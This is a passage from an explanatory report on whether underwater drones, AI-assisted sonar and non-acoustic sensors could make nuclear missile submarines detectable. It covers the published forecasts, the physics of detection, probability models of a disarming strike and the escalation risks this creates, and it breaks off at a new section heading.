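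A drone that could attack a submarine would go further than these listening systems. On 13 September 2026, at a test range in Scotland, the Royal Navy's 12-metre underwater drone XV Excalibur fired an American Mk 48, a heavyweight torpedo for use against ships and submarines. Britain and the United States said neither had launched one from an uncrewed underwater vehicle before. The British government called the test a live firing, while the US Navy said the torpedo was an exercise one (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*).

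The trial was meant to show that the torpedo and the drone would work together mechanically, electrically and in software. Officials did not report that Excalibur had found a target for itself. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) says that the next phase will use a different drone and cover command and control, as well as tactics for such weapons. Command will be hard because a drone that has found a submarine but cannot contact its commanders must either wait for permission and risk losing the target, or let its software decide whether to fire.

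### China's drones and sensors

China has the most ambitious plans for underwater drones. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, describes two designs about 40 metres long, well over a third of the length of a Chinese attack submarine. China was testing both in the South China Sea by autumn 2025. The United States has no comparable project. China showed other large underwater drones at a military parade in September 2025, and Horowitz lists anti-submarine warfare among the navy's intended uses for them, along with surveillance, laying mines and attacking seabed cables.

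Observers can judge a drone's size when it appears in a parade or at a quay, but they learn very little about its sonar. Horowitz warns that public information is limited and calls his conclusions "necessarily tentative". One smaller model, the UUV-300, appeared at an arms fair in 2024 with the ability to launch torpedoes, but its status since then is unclear.

China also wants to connect its sensors in a network called Transparent Ocean, which has five layers:

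- listening arrays and observatories on the seabed, joined by cables
- buoys that relay messages by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- satellites that observe the ocean
- AI software, the "Deep Blue Brain", that combines the data

The name echoes the idea of transparent oceans, in which sensors and computing make submerged submarines reliably detectable. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to achieve this because communicating underwater is difficult. The sources he cites describe university research and prototypes, and he judges that the network is still in development, from the sensors to the algorithms. He still considers the network a clear threat to American superiority over time, especially in the seas close to China, where cables can reach and China can install many sensors. He worries most about American attack submarines, which would have to operate in those waters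 in a war over Taiwan.

Some Chinese researchers are trying to detect submarines without sound. Horowitz cites a report that one group had tested a quantum magnetometer, a very sensitive detector of magnetic fields, on a drone in the hope of picking up the faint magnetic ripples that a passing submarine leaves. He points out that tracking submarines this way would take a huge network of sensors, even in a limited area such as the Taiwan Strait. Peck mentions a 2025 claim in Chinese media that researchers had built an AI system that evaluates sonobuoy data together with the temperature and saltiness of the water. The approach is sensible, since both affect how sound travels, but a media report of a laboratory result is weak evidence of what the Chinese navy can do at sea.

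### What limits underwater drones

Better software does not give a drone more energy. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. A drone that can travel for 100 hours at 5 km/h, covering 500 km, would last about 12.5 hours at 10 km/h and cover about 125 km. The sonar and computers also use power, and active sonar uses a lot.

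Horowitz gives these figures for four large underwater drones:

| Drone | Length | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Chinese designs | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km |
| UUV-300 (China) | 11.5 m | 9 km/h | 834 km |

A drone is unlikely to reach its full range at its top speed. Even if the UUV-300 could, it would last only 90 hours. Batfish travelled more than 16,000 km while trailing one Soviet submarine, about ten times Ghost Shark's range and well beyond Orca's. Orca also has to come up to recharge its batteries, because its diesel-electric engine needs air.

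A missile submarine can exceed 37 km/h. It would make more noise at that speed, but it could leave Orca or Ghost Shark behind in a few hours. Of the drones in the table, only the largest Chinese designs might keep up, if their claimed speed is accurate.

Gliders last much longer but are far too slow to follow a submarine, so they have to wait for one to come to them. Suppose 100 gliders are scattered over 1,000,000 km² and each can detect a submarine within 1 km. A submarine moving at 10 km/h would pass within range of one about every 500 hours, or three weeks, and would be out of range within 12 minutes. A navy would get an occasional detection and would need something faster close enough to act on it.

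Communication is the other major limit. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a submerged drone has to send messages by sound. A message takes 20 seconds to cross 30 km, and anyone in range with a hydrophone may hear it. Acoustic modems also send data slowly. In a hypothetical case where a hydrophone produces 64,000 bits a second and the modem can send 1,000, an hour of sound would take 64 hours to transmit, but a 500-bit contact report would take half a second.

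This is why AI on board the drone is so useful. If the software can pick out the sounds that matter, the drone needs to send only a short report. The disadvantage is that the navy can't then combine raw data from several drones.

A drone can send more data by surfacing and using a satellite, but then an enemy may see it or detect its radio signal. It also can't report between surfacings, so if it surfaces every six hours, a sighting may be six hours old when it arrives, and the submarine may be far away. Seabed cables carry far more data without sending a radio signal that an enemy could detect, which is one reason China's network would begin with them, but sensors connected to cables have to stay in one place.

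### How quickly drones enter service

Boeing was supposed to deliver the first Orca to the US Navy in December 2020. It arrived three years late, and DefenseScoop reported that the Navy took it for more trials. Orca's main purpose is to travel long distances and lay mines, so its delivery did not add a submarine hunter to the fleet.

The problem is wider than one drone. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver new technology quickly and within budget. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said that the Navy's drone work had been scattered across too many offices, with "no urgency, and no path to scale". *All eyes on FY-26 as Pentagon pushes forward with uncrewed acoustic network* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the Navy also left a network of small uncrewed acoustic sensors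 out of its 2025 budget request, although the Secretary of Defense's office supported the idea.

The pace appears to be picking up. Congress has since provided $5 billion for uncrewed vessels, including $3.6 billion for surface ships. Excalibur fired its torpedo eight months after the Royal Navy received it. According to UKPOL's *AUKUS Partners Announce New Underwater Drone Project*, Britain, Australia and the United States are jointly developing equipment for underwater drones that could be used for anti-submarine warfare, among other purposes. They expect the first of this equipment to enter service from 2027.

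Horowitz expects China's efforts over the next 10 to 15 years to look much like America's. But he thinks China could easily field the new systems first, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy equipment that does not yet work perfectly.

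## Could a country's whole submarine force be exposed?

A disarming strike can fail if a single missile submarine survives to fire back, so the attacker would have to find every boat at sea and track them all until the attack. Some analysts expect submarines to become detectable throughout the oceans as early as the 2030s, while others think they will stay hidden for decades.

### Forecasts of transparency

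The most detailed forecast comes from Australia. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans*, put the chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80%. Most of the nine authors worked at the Australian National University. They thought nobody could predict science in detail more than about ten years ahead, so they did not bet on any one sensor. They asked instead whether whole fields would advance far enough to support a dense mesh of sensors in space, in the air, on the surface and underwater. They worked in four steps:

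1. At a workshop they chose ten factors, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and the technology for hiding submarines. Each started with a 50% chance of developing far enough to matter.
2. They judged how strongly each factor would drive others. For example, if batteries improve enough, they thought it 75% likely that autonomous vehicles will too.
3. They drew opinions on the factors from 16 papers and articles, and gave more weight to those they considered more reliable.
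4. Intelfuze, a program developed for intelligence agencies, combined the judgements into one probability.

They then ran the model again with some of the factors neutralised:

| Assumptions | Chance of transparent oceans by the 2050s |
|---|---|
| All factors included | 80% |
| No help from geography | 71% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% |
| Neither | 83% |

The 71% applies to a country without the West's favourable geography, such as one searching for American submarines.

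These numbers are only as reliable as the opinions behind them, which favoured detection over concealment. Bradbury and colleagues rated nearly every advance in detection 90% likely, but never gave the technology for hiding submarines more than 75%. One of their sources for the 90% on new sensors was a paper about surveying sharks from traces of DNA in seawater, a very different task from finding a submarine. A 2015 report by the naval analyst Bryan Clark supplied evidence on eight of the ten factors, so the evidence is less independent than a list of 16 sources suggests.

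The model also treats each advance as making transparency more likely, although several look more like requirements. A working mesh would need good enough sensors, vehicles, batteries and communications, and somebody able to integrate them. If each of these five had an independent 90% chance, the chance of all five would be 59%. At 75% each, it would be 24%.

Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large objects such as submarines in it. A navy might be able to detect submarines and still be unable to follow every enemy boat at once, so even if the 80% figure is right, it is not the chance that a disarming strike would work.

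David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, expects the change much sooner. He wrote in 2025 that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. He says AI will combine faint signals from satellites, uncrewed ships, underwater drones and seabed cables, and learn to predict where submarines go.

Stupples gives no probability, and he admits the vision is "technically ambitious" for now. He also says that Sea Hunter has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods, a claim missing from its makers' accounts. The comparison with radar overstates how easily submarines could be found, because radio waves travel hundreds of kilometres through air but hardly any distance through seawater. Bombers also kept reaching their targets after radar could detect them.

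### Sensors that do not rely on sound

Modern submarines are so quiet that much of the case that they could be exposed depends on detecting traces other than sound. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies in the debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. A missile submarine is a steel vessel about 170 metres long, so it can't avoid disturbing the water and the Earth's magnetic field, but it can make these disturbances harder to detect by moving slowly and staying deep.

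Radar satellites cannot see into the sea, but they can look for a submarine's effects on the surface. They use synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. One effect is the Kelvin wake, the V-shaped pattern of waves behind a moving vessel. If the vessel is submerged, its depth weakens the main waves by a factor of roughly

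exp(−gd/U²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), d is the depth and U is the speed. At 100 metres and 40 km/h, the factor is about 1 in 3,000. At 10 km/h it is about 1 in 10⁵⁵, so in practice there is no wave to see.

A submarine also leaves behind turbulence and slow waves between layers of water with different densities. These can spread to the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked hard to detect them by radar from the 1970s on. Stefanick cites a more recent Chinese simulation in which radar could pick out a submerged body's wake under the right conditions, but the chance dropped sharply if the body was slow or deep or the wind was strong. He finds no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect slow, deep submarines with few false alarms. It would also be hard to track a moving submarine with a satellite that returned only every six hours.

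Lidar sends pulses of laser light into the water and looks for reflections. Water absorbs and scatters the light in both directions, which limits how deep lidar can reach. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, gives a depth of 200 metres for a US Navy programme. Bradbury and colleagues cite a news report that China wants to use satellites to pinpoint submarines as deep as 500 metres.

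Stefanick estimates how much laser power a satellite would need to search for submarines. The satellite moves at about 7,000 metres per second, so it passes over a submarine 10 metres wide in 1/700 of a second. To fit three pulses into that time, the laser must fire about 2,000 a second. At 1 joule per pulse, the minimum in one published model, that takes about 2 kilowatts. This is conceivable, since laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts, but it covers only a narrow line beneath the satellite. Searching a strip 10 km wide just as densely would take about 1,000 times the power, or 2 megawatts. Cloud would still block the light, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50% and nearly 80%. Any other object about 10 metres across, such as a whale, could cause a false alarm.

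Slowing down does less to hide a submarine from magnetic detectors, because a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field even when it is still. But the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes a detector eight times as sensitive. Stefanick puts the present range at about 1 km. Stupples says quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a hull from tens of kilometres away. Extending the range from 1 km to 20 km would take a detector 8,000 times as sensitive.

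A more sensitive detector also picks up more of the magnetic signals from rocks, waves and natural changes in the Earth's field, so sensitivity may not be the main obstacle, either. In an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez concluded that quantum sensors do not address the current limits on detection. Lindsay Rand (2023) surveyed experimental results and the theory behind them in *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, and expected evolutionary rather than revolutionary gains over the following ten years.

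A smaller breakthrough could still matter. Stefanick mentions claims that quantum detectors could find a missile submarine from 6 km away. An aircraft carrying such a detector at 300 km/h, with few false alarms, would sweep a path 12 km wide and search 3,600 km² an hour, 36 times as much as the underwater searcher in the earlier example. A hundred of these aircraft could sweep 1,000,000 km² once in about three hours. The 6 km claim therefore deserves careful testing, but nobody has publicly shown that such a detector works against a real submarine on patrol.

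China has announced a drone-carried quantum detector and a system that looks for faint magnetic signatures linked to Kelvin wakes, according to 19FortyFive's *China's Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare*. The article describes both as emerging tools, not proven ones. The wake detector would also have little signal to detect from a slow, deep submarine, because the waves would be so weak.

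Electric fields and gravity look less promising. Stefanick reports that a submarine's electric field stands out from natural noise only within tens of metres. Gravity surveys by ship or aircraft have a resolution of 1 to 10 km, which is much too coarse to find a submarine. A submerged submarine also weighs about as much as the water it displaces, so it barely changes the gravity around it.

Stupples also suggests using undersea internet cables to listen for submarines. Engineers can measure tiny strains in a cable's optical fibres, so the cable could act as a very long microphone. This would give navies many more places to listen from. But the submarine's sound would still have to reach the cable and stand out from the noise, and Sanchez doubts that advanced acoustic sensors would make a meaningful difference.

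### Would better technology help the hunter or the hunted?

AI can help sonar separate faint signals from noise, which raises the processing gain in the sonar equation. Suppose, for illustration, that it added 6 decibels. If sound spread evenly in all directions, the detection range and sweep width would both double, and the search would take half as long. In Stefanick's example of ten attack submarines looking for five missile submarines, the time needed for a 95% chance of finding any particular missile submarine would fall from about 180 days to 90. That would help the hunter, but 90 days is still far too long for a sudden disarming strike.

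Sanchez calls the gains from AI evolutionary, judging by what algorithms have achieved in unclassified research. Stefanick adds that published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Other trends may cancel some of the gain. Submarines are getting quieter, and *Climate Change and Military Power* finds that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it covers.

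Stefanick argues more broadly that the same technology will protect missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than it threatens them. A country defending a bastion can connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable, repair them easily, use active sonar without worrying about being heard, and lay remotely controlled mines. Its fixed sensors also record the same water continuously, which gives AI plenty of data on normal background noise. The hunter's drones have to travel much further, stay quiet and run on the energy they carry.

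Russia and China are building such defences. Stefanick cites reports that Russia planned at least four large seabed sonar systems, one with sensors up to 160 km offshore. In 2017, Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

The United States relies on the size of the open ocean instead. Stefanick calculates that an enemy would need 100,000 drones on station to trail submarines across 10 million km², if drones can signal one another over 10 km. A drone would run out of energy long before the submarine returned home, so it would have to hand over to another. Nobody could know in advance where this would happen, so drones would have to be stationed every 10 km across the whole area. Many more would be in transit or under repair. A signal loud enough to travel 10 km might also alert the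 submarine.

This number is very sensitive to the calling distance, and at 50 km it would drop to 4,000. Uncrewed surface ships can use radio, so they don't face the same limit. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* gives a reported price of $20 million each for one type, against $1 billion for a new American frigate, so a navy could buy 50 for the price of one frigate. But the submarine's owner could see them coming, and they would be easy to attack in a bastion.

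AI may also improve deception. Stefanick cites a 2019 essay in which Geist and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal suggested that military deception would be AI's "killer app". Software could generate false submarine sounds or misleading messages. Stefanick expects this to be a modest improvement on decoys that play recordings.

A Chinese simulation seems at first to contradict him. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that AI could cut a submarine's chance of surviving to 5%. Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* traces the figure to a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at a Chinese helicopter research institute.

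In *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal point out that the simulation assumed several linked layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how the target sounds. They see no proof that China has developed and tested such a network. It would also need so much equipment that it would work mainly in waters China already controls, or in narrow passages.

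On balance, this supports Stefanick's argument. A network like that would mostly endanger American attack submarines that came close to China, and would make China's own missile submarines safer. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean elsewhere to hide in.

### The arithmetic of destroying every boat

If an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each of n submarines at sea, and destroying one doesn't change the chance of destroying another, then the chance of destroying all of them is pⁿ.

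| Boats at sea | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would probably fail to destroy them all, and on average one would survive. If the roughly 970 warheads that the United States has deployed on submarines were spread evenly over its 14 boats, the surviving boat would carry about 70.

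Even a 90% chance of destroying a single submarine is hard to achieve. The attacker has to find the boat, identify it, track it until the order to attack arrives and then hit it. With a 90% chance of success at each of the four steps, the chance of destroying one boat is 66%, and the chance of destroying ten is about 1.5%.

The attacker also has to track all the boats at once. In Stefanick's example, there is a 28% chance that the hunters have detected only one or two of the five boats after 60 days. He estimates that American patrol areas are about ten times larger than Russian or Chinese ones and would take about ten times as long to search, so the 180 days would become almost five years.

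But the chances may not be independent. Boats of the same class have similar hulls and machinery, so a sensor that can find one can probably find the others. An enemy who broke the navy's codes might learn where every boat was. In principle, an enemy could also attach a tracking device to each boat in port. Stefanick thinks this very unlikely, because the owner can inspect the hulls and could also detect any signal strong enough for the enemy to receive.

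A shared weakness makes losing the whole force more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker has a breakthrough that lets it destroy every boat for certain, and that without the breakthrough it has an 80% chance of destroying each one. Any one boat still has a 90% chance of being destroyed (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8), but the chance of losing all ten rises from 35% to 55% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰). If all the boats shared the same fate, the chance of losing them all would be 90% however many there were, so building more submarines of the same kind would give no extra protection.

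When the boats' fates are linked, the whole fleet can also survive. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all ten boats survive, perhaps because jamming or a cut cable has disabled the hunter's entire network. The average number of survivors is still one.

The Soviet Union came closest to having its whole submarine force exposed. Its boats were all noisy, and Admiral Jeremiah believed the US Navy knew where every one of them was. So even a large fleet can be exposed if the hunter is quiet enough by comparison. American crews could practise trailing the boats in peacetime, but they could not test whether they would sink them all at once.

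Britain and France may each have only one nuclear-armed submarine at sea. Their other boats are easy targets in port, where satellites can see them. If an attacker had a 50% chance of destroying each submarine at sea, and the risks were independent, it would have a 50% chance of destroying Britain's one boat, a 25% chance of destroying both if Britain sent out a second, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying ten American boats. France, unlike Britain, would still have nuclear-armed aircraft if it lost its submarines.

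Stefanick assesses only the American, Russian and Chinese forces. His confidence rests largely on the difficulty of finding several boats, so it does not fully apply to a country with only one at sea. The collision of HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant also suggests that the British and French navies favour some of the same waters, because two submarines placed at random in the Atlantic would almost never meet. That overlap would help a hunter decide where to look.

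China can be in a similar position. Asia Times says missile submarines could be "a brittle deterrent" because losing the only boat on patrol could remove the whole sea-based part of China's arsenal, though China would still have its land-based missiles.

### What the two camps disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about dates. Stefanick's argument covers the next 20 years, to about 2045, though he expects it to hold for longer. Bradbury and colleagues write about the 2050s, so both could be right. Only Stupples's forecast, for the 2030s, clearly conflicts with Stefanick and Sanchez, and it has the least evidence behind it.

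They also differ over how to treat discoveries not yet made. Sanchez and Stefanick ask what known physical effects would allow. Bradbury and colleagues reason that 30 years is long enough for surprises, as lasers and gene editing once were. Ruling out such surprises would be unwise, especially if AI speeds up sensor research, but a surprise could just as well help submarines hide. Past expectations are also a reason for caution. Rand studied five earlier technologies, including missile defence and psychic "remote viewing", and found that the United States had often invested too much in such ideas to guard against being surprised.

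Another disagreement is over whether many weak signals can be combined into a reliable one. Suppose a submarine is somewhere in an area of 1,000,000 squares, each 1 km². A sensor that detects it 90% of the time, with a 1% false-alarm rate, will wrongly flag about 10,000 squares. If a second, unrelated sensor has to agree, about 100 wrong squares remain, a third leaves about one, and a fourth probably leaves none. The chance that all four detect the submarine is 66%. Combining sensors appeals to Stupples because it can remove nearly all the false alarms and still find the submarine more often than not.

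The result depends on having four sensors that are each good at detecting submarines. If each detected a slow, deep submarine only 5% of the time, all four would detect it together about once in 160,000 attempts. Software can combine weaker evidence in better ways than requiring every sensor to agree, but it then needs much more raw data, which is hard to send from underwater. The same object can also cause false alarms in several sensors. A shipwreck, for example, might both reflect sonar and disturb the magnetic field.

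Stefanick assumes that submarine owners will see a threat coming. A network that could watch whole oceans would need so many satellites, sensors and communication links that the owners would notice and prepare jamming and decoys. Mendenhall (2018) gives a reason to doubt this in *Fluid Foundations*, pointing out that civilian needs, such as studying climate change, increasingly drive progress in ocean sensing. A network built for science would attract less suspicion, and a navy might later find a way to use its data. Mendenhall also treats transparency as a matter of degree that changes over time, so a force could gradually become less safe without any obvious moment of exposure.

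Finally, all these assessments rely on public information. *See-through seas* quotes an American review of nuclear policy that found "no known, near-term credible threats" to the country's missile submarines. The reviewers presumably had access to secret intelligence, but they could only judge the threats they knew about. A navy that had learned to find missile submarines would have good reason to keep that secret, as the US Navy did for two decades after the Batfish operation.

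## How could a threat to submarines make nuclear war more likely?

A government can't be sure whether an enemy has found its submarines, so in a crisis it has to act on what it fears. Lieber and Press (2017, *International Security*) call hiding a "fail deadly" way to protect weapons, because a hidden force can go from very safe to completely exposed almost overnight, perhaps without its owner knowing. A hunt for submarines can therefore raise the risk of war long before it is able to destroy them all. It could do so even if the hunter had found none, as long as the other side believed some had been found.

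### Firing the missiles before losing them

Land-based missiles have long created pressure to "use it or lose it", because an enemy knows where they are. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, argues that drones could bring the same pressure to submarines. It might happen like this:

1. During a crisis, a government sees a sign that the enemy is tracking its missile submarines. One of them may have failed to report, for example.
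2. The government concludes that the enemy could destroy most of the force and may be about to try.
3. It compares firing now with waiting and perhaps having little left to fire.
4. It fires first, either at the enemy's nuclear forces or at the ships and submarines doing the hunting.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, treated this as a choice between two options, Strike and Wait. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a country loses nothing if it waits and the crisis passes. It loses 100 if it waits and the enemy disarms it. If it strikes first it loses 40, because the enemy retaliates with whatever weapons survive. If p is the feared chance of being disarmed, then

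expected loss from waiting = 100p

expected loss from striking first = 40

Waiting is better as long as p is below 40%. At 35% the expected loss from waiting is 35, and at 45% it is 45. This rise of ten percentage points changes the better choice, even though the leader still thinks the enemy will probably not attack. A rise from 5% to 15% would not change it, because p would still be below 40%.

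The tipping point depends on what the enemy could do in return:

| Enemy's response to a first strike | Loss from striking first | Striking first is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 10 | 10% |
| Retaliation with a damaged force | 40 | 40% |
| Retaliation with most of its force | 95 | 95% |

The last row shows why a few surviving submarines may be enough to deter an attack. For the same reason, Russia or China might fear for its submarines and still have little to gain from an all-out attack on the United States, whose submarines would survive to retaliate. The pressure to attack is greatest when both sides' forces are exposed. The first row could describe a smaller step, such as firing a nuclear weapon at the hunters at sea, if the leader believed the enemy would not respond in kind.

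The example assumes that the leader has a definite figure for p, cares only about expected losses and must choose immediately between two options. Real leaders can also negotiate or send more submarines to sea, and they may be unwilling to kill millions of people because of a calculation. The numbers show how the choice could change, but we can't use them to estimate how often it would.

A country hunting enemy submarines might attack even if it isn't certain of destroying them all. Suppose it values destroying the whole enemy force at 10, a failed attempt at −100, and waiting at 0. If s is the chance of success, attacking is better than waiting when 10s − 100(1 − s) is above 0, which requires s to be above about 91%. But if the country also fears being attacked, and so values waiting at −20, the required chance of success falls to about 73%.

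Each side's fear can also increase the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether this could multiply a small initial danger, even between two rational players who understood the problem. For illustration, suppose each side starts with a 10% fear of attack and adds half of the other side's fear. Both end up at 20%, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If they add three-quarters instead, both end up at 40%, the tipping point in the first example.

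Most countries with missile submarines would still have land-based missiles or bombers if they lost the submarines, which reduces the pressure to fire early. But these weapons have become easier to destroy too. Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and that the larger type of submarine warhead had an 80% chance in 2017. Two of these larger warheads would have a 96% chance if their failures were independent. Mobile launchers are harder to find, but *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes a large American effort to track them. The goal of that effort in the 1980s was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet Union's mobile missiles.

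### Loosening control of the weapons

A government that fears losing its submarines can also prepare to retaliate faster. It might send more boats to sea, plan to launch its land-based missiles as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or allow commanders to fire without further orders. These measures make retaliation more certain, but some also make it easier to start a war by mistake.

Sending boats to sea is the safest of the three, because a submarine in port is an easy target. But an opponent may take it as preparation for an attack. Polmar and Moore's *Cold War Strategic ASW* describes how the Soviet Union normally kept most of its submarines in port at fairly high readiness and planned to send them out in a crisis. American satellites could have shown the boats leaving, but not whether Moscow wanted to protect them or use them.

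Launching on warning is more dangerous than waiting because leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. If they no longer trust their submarines to survive, they have less reason to wait, so a false warning becomes more dangerous, even one unrelated to the sea.

Pre-delegation means allowing commanders to fire without a further order. It protects against an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications, but a commander who has merely lost contact might conclude that a war has begun. Long and Green point out that even countries facing serious threats have been reluctant to pre-delegate, especially for long-range weapons. They found no evidence that Pakistan had pre-delegated even for its short-range weapons, although analysts had described strong pressures to do so.

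A government whose submarines are under threat might also automate more of its nuclear operations to respond faster. But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that operators may trust a faulty system too much.

### Building more weapons

The slower response is to build a larger force. A government that wants 100 warheads to survive an attack needs about 111 if it expects 90% of them to survive, 200 if it fears that only half will, and 500 if it fears that only a fifth will. The government may see the extra warheads as insurance, but its opponent has to consider what would happen if the government fired all 500 first. The opponent may then want more weapons too, or better ways to destroy the new ones.

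Lieber and Press expect countries to keep several kinds of nuclear forces in case an enemy finds a way to destroy one of them. They also warn that cutting arsenals while sensors improve makes a disarming strike easier, because the attacker has fewer targets to destroy. The political scientist Brendan Green, whose work is discussed in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, argues that the Cold War nuclear stalemate was fragile enough to give the superpowers rational reasons to keep competing, even when each could apparently destroy the other. Baker adds that allies who doubted a protector's submarines might want their own nuclear weapons.

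An arms race does not necessarily lead to war. If the new weapons are hard to find and destroy, they may restore the confidence that submarines used to provide. Lieber and Press think wealthy countries can keep their forces safe, but at considerable cost. A poorer country facing a rich opponent is likely to fare worse, because it may remain vulnerable even after years of building. In either case, a war fought with larger arsenals could kill more people.

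### When ordinary fighting reaches the missile submarines

A war at sea could endanger missile submarines without anyone deciding to attack them. China is believed to keep its missile submarines in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and may also use parts of the East China Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf, according to Stefanick. Russia's missile submarines probably operate in the Barents and Kara Seas and around the Sea of Okhotsk and Kamchatka. In a war with either country, the United States would have strong reasons to send attack submarines to some of these places to hunt warships and other attack submarines.

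Submarine hunters might not always know which kind of submarine they had found. In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, Perse (1986) reviewed official American statements from 1970 to 1985. In some of them, officials said that the Navy could not distinguish Soviet attack submarines from missile submarines. The Navy did learn to recognise individual boats, but a crew that expects a torpedo at any moment may fire before it is sure.

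Suppose a bastion contains 12 attack submarines and four missile submarines, and the hunters can't tell them apart. If they sink two boats at random, there is a 45% chance that at least one is a missile submarine. If they sink five, the chance is 82%.

The hunters could also endanger the missile submarines by destroying the forces that protect them. China and Russia guard their bastions with ships, aircraft and attack submarines, which an American commander might see as ordinary targets. Deliberately sinking these escorts could be what Horowitz and colleagues call inadvertent escalation, in which a state means to act but does not know that its opponent will see the act as crossing a line. They distinguish this from accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not mean to do, for example through human error. Sinking a missile submarine by mistake would be accidental escalation.

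Either one might look to Beijing or Moscow like the start of a disarming strike. Missile submarines transmit as little as possible, so a government might not know for some time whether a silent submarine was sunk, damaged or still hiding. Leaders would then have to choose between waiting for more information, warning the enemy to stop and using a nuclear weapon.

Linton Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine commander, argued in 1993 that hunting Russia's submarines would not force a "use or lose" decision on Russia. He reasoned that an attacker would sink them one at a time over days or weeks, and that no single loss would justify the catastrophe of a nuclear strike. He also thought that no prudent planner could count on sinking even a large part of the Russian force.

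This argument is good when a country has many submarines at sea, but weaker when it has only one or two. Britain could lose its whole retaliatory force in an afternoon. China might lose every submarine on patrol almost as quickly, but it would have less reason to panic because most of its warheads are on land. Russia relies on its submarines more than China does but less than Britain.

Dismukes (2020), who led a group that advised US Navy planners during the Cold War, reports in *The Return of Great-Power Competition* that the Navy has recently talked of using its submarines to "deny the bastions", which means deliberately hunting Russia's missile submarines. He believes that success would be far worse than failure, because Russia would almost certainly use nuclear weapons against the American submarines. The United States has no such weapons to respond with at sea. He also sees no clear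 goal that would justify risking a nuclear attack on American territory.

Commanders could reduce the danger by keeping their attack submarines away from the bastions, but they would give up a military advantage, and enemy attack submarines could then shelter there too.

### Finding a drone behind a submarine

Drones could create a similar problem before any fighting starts. If a missile submarine's crew found a drone following them during a crisis, they might not know whether it was armed, how long it had been there or whether other drones were following the rest of the fleet. Their government might treat the drone as evidence that the enemy was preparing to attack, and order the crew to destroy it or try to lose it. If the crew succeeded, the drone's owner would lose track of the submarine and might wonder whether it was getting ready to launch.

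How much one drone should change the government's mind depends on how common drones are. Suppose that, before finding it, the government thought there was a 5% chance that the enemy could follow its whole fleet. If the enemy could, there would be a 50% chance of catching one of its drones. If it couldn't, there would be a 5% chance of catching a stray. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the enemy can follow the fleet rises to

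(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 34%

But if drones were so common that the crew had a 50% chance of meeting one either way, finding one would not change the original 5% chance. The first drones found may therefore cause more alarm than those found later, once governments are used to them.

Baker warns that faulty software could also cause a drone to collide with a submarine or behave in a way its owner did not intend. Polmar and Moore give unofficial estimates of 20 to 40 collisions between crewed nuclear submarines during the Cold War, none of which led to a war. Because a drone has no crew, its owner may find its loss easier to accept, but may also be more willing to send it close to a missile submarine.

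The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a submarine's crew can misinterpret being hunted. American warships were pursuing B-59, a Soviet diesel-electric submarine with a nuclear torpedo. Witnesses aboard later said its captain thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to arm the torpedo. In the end he did not fire it.

### Could watching submarines prevent a surprise attack?

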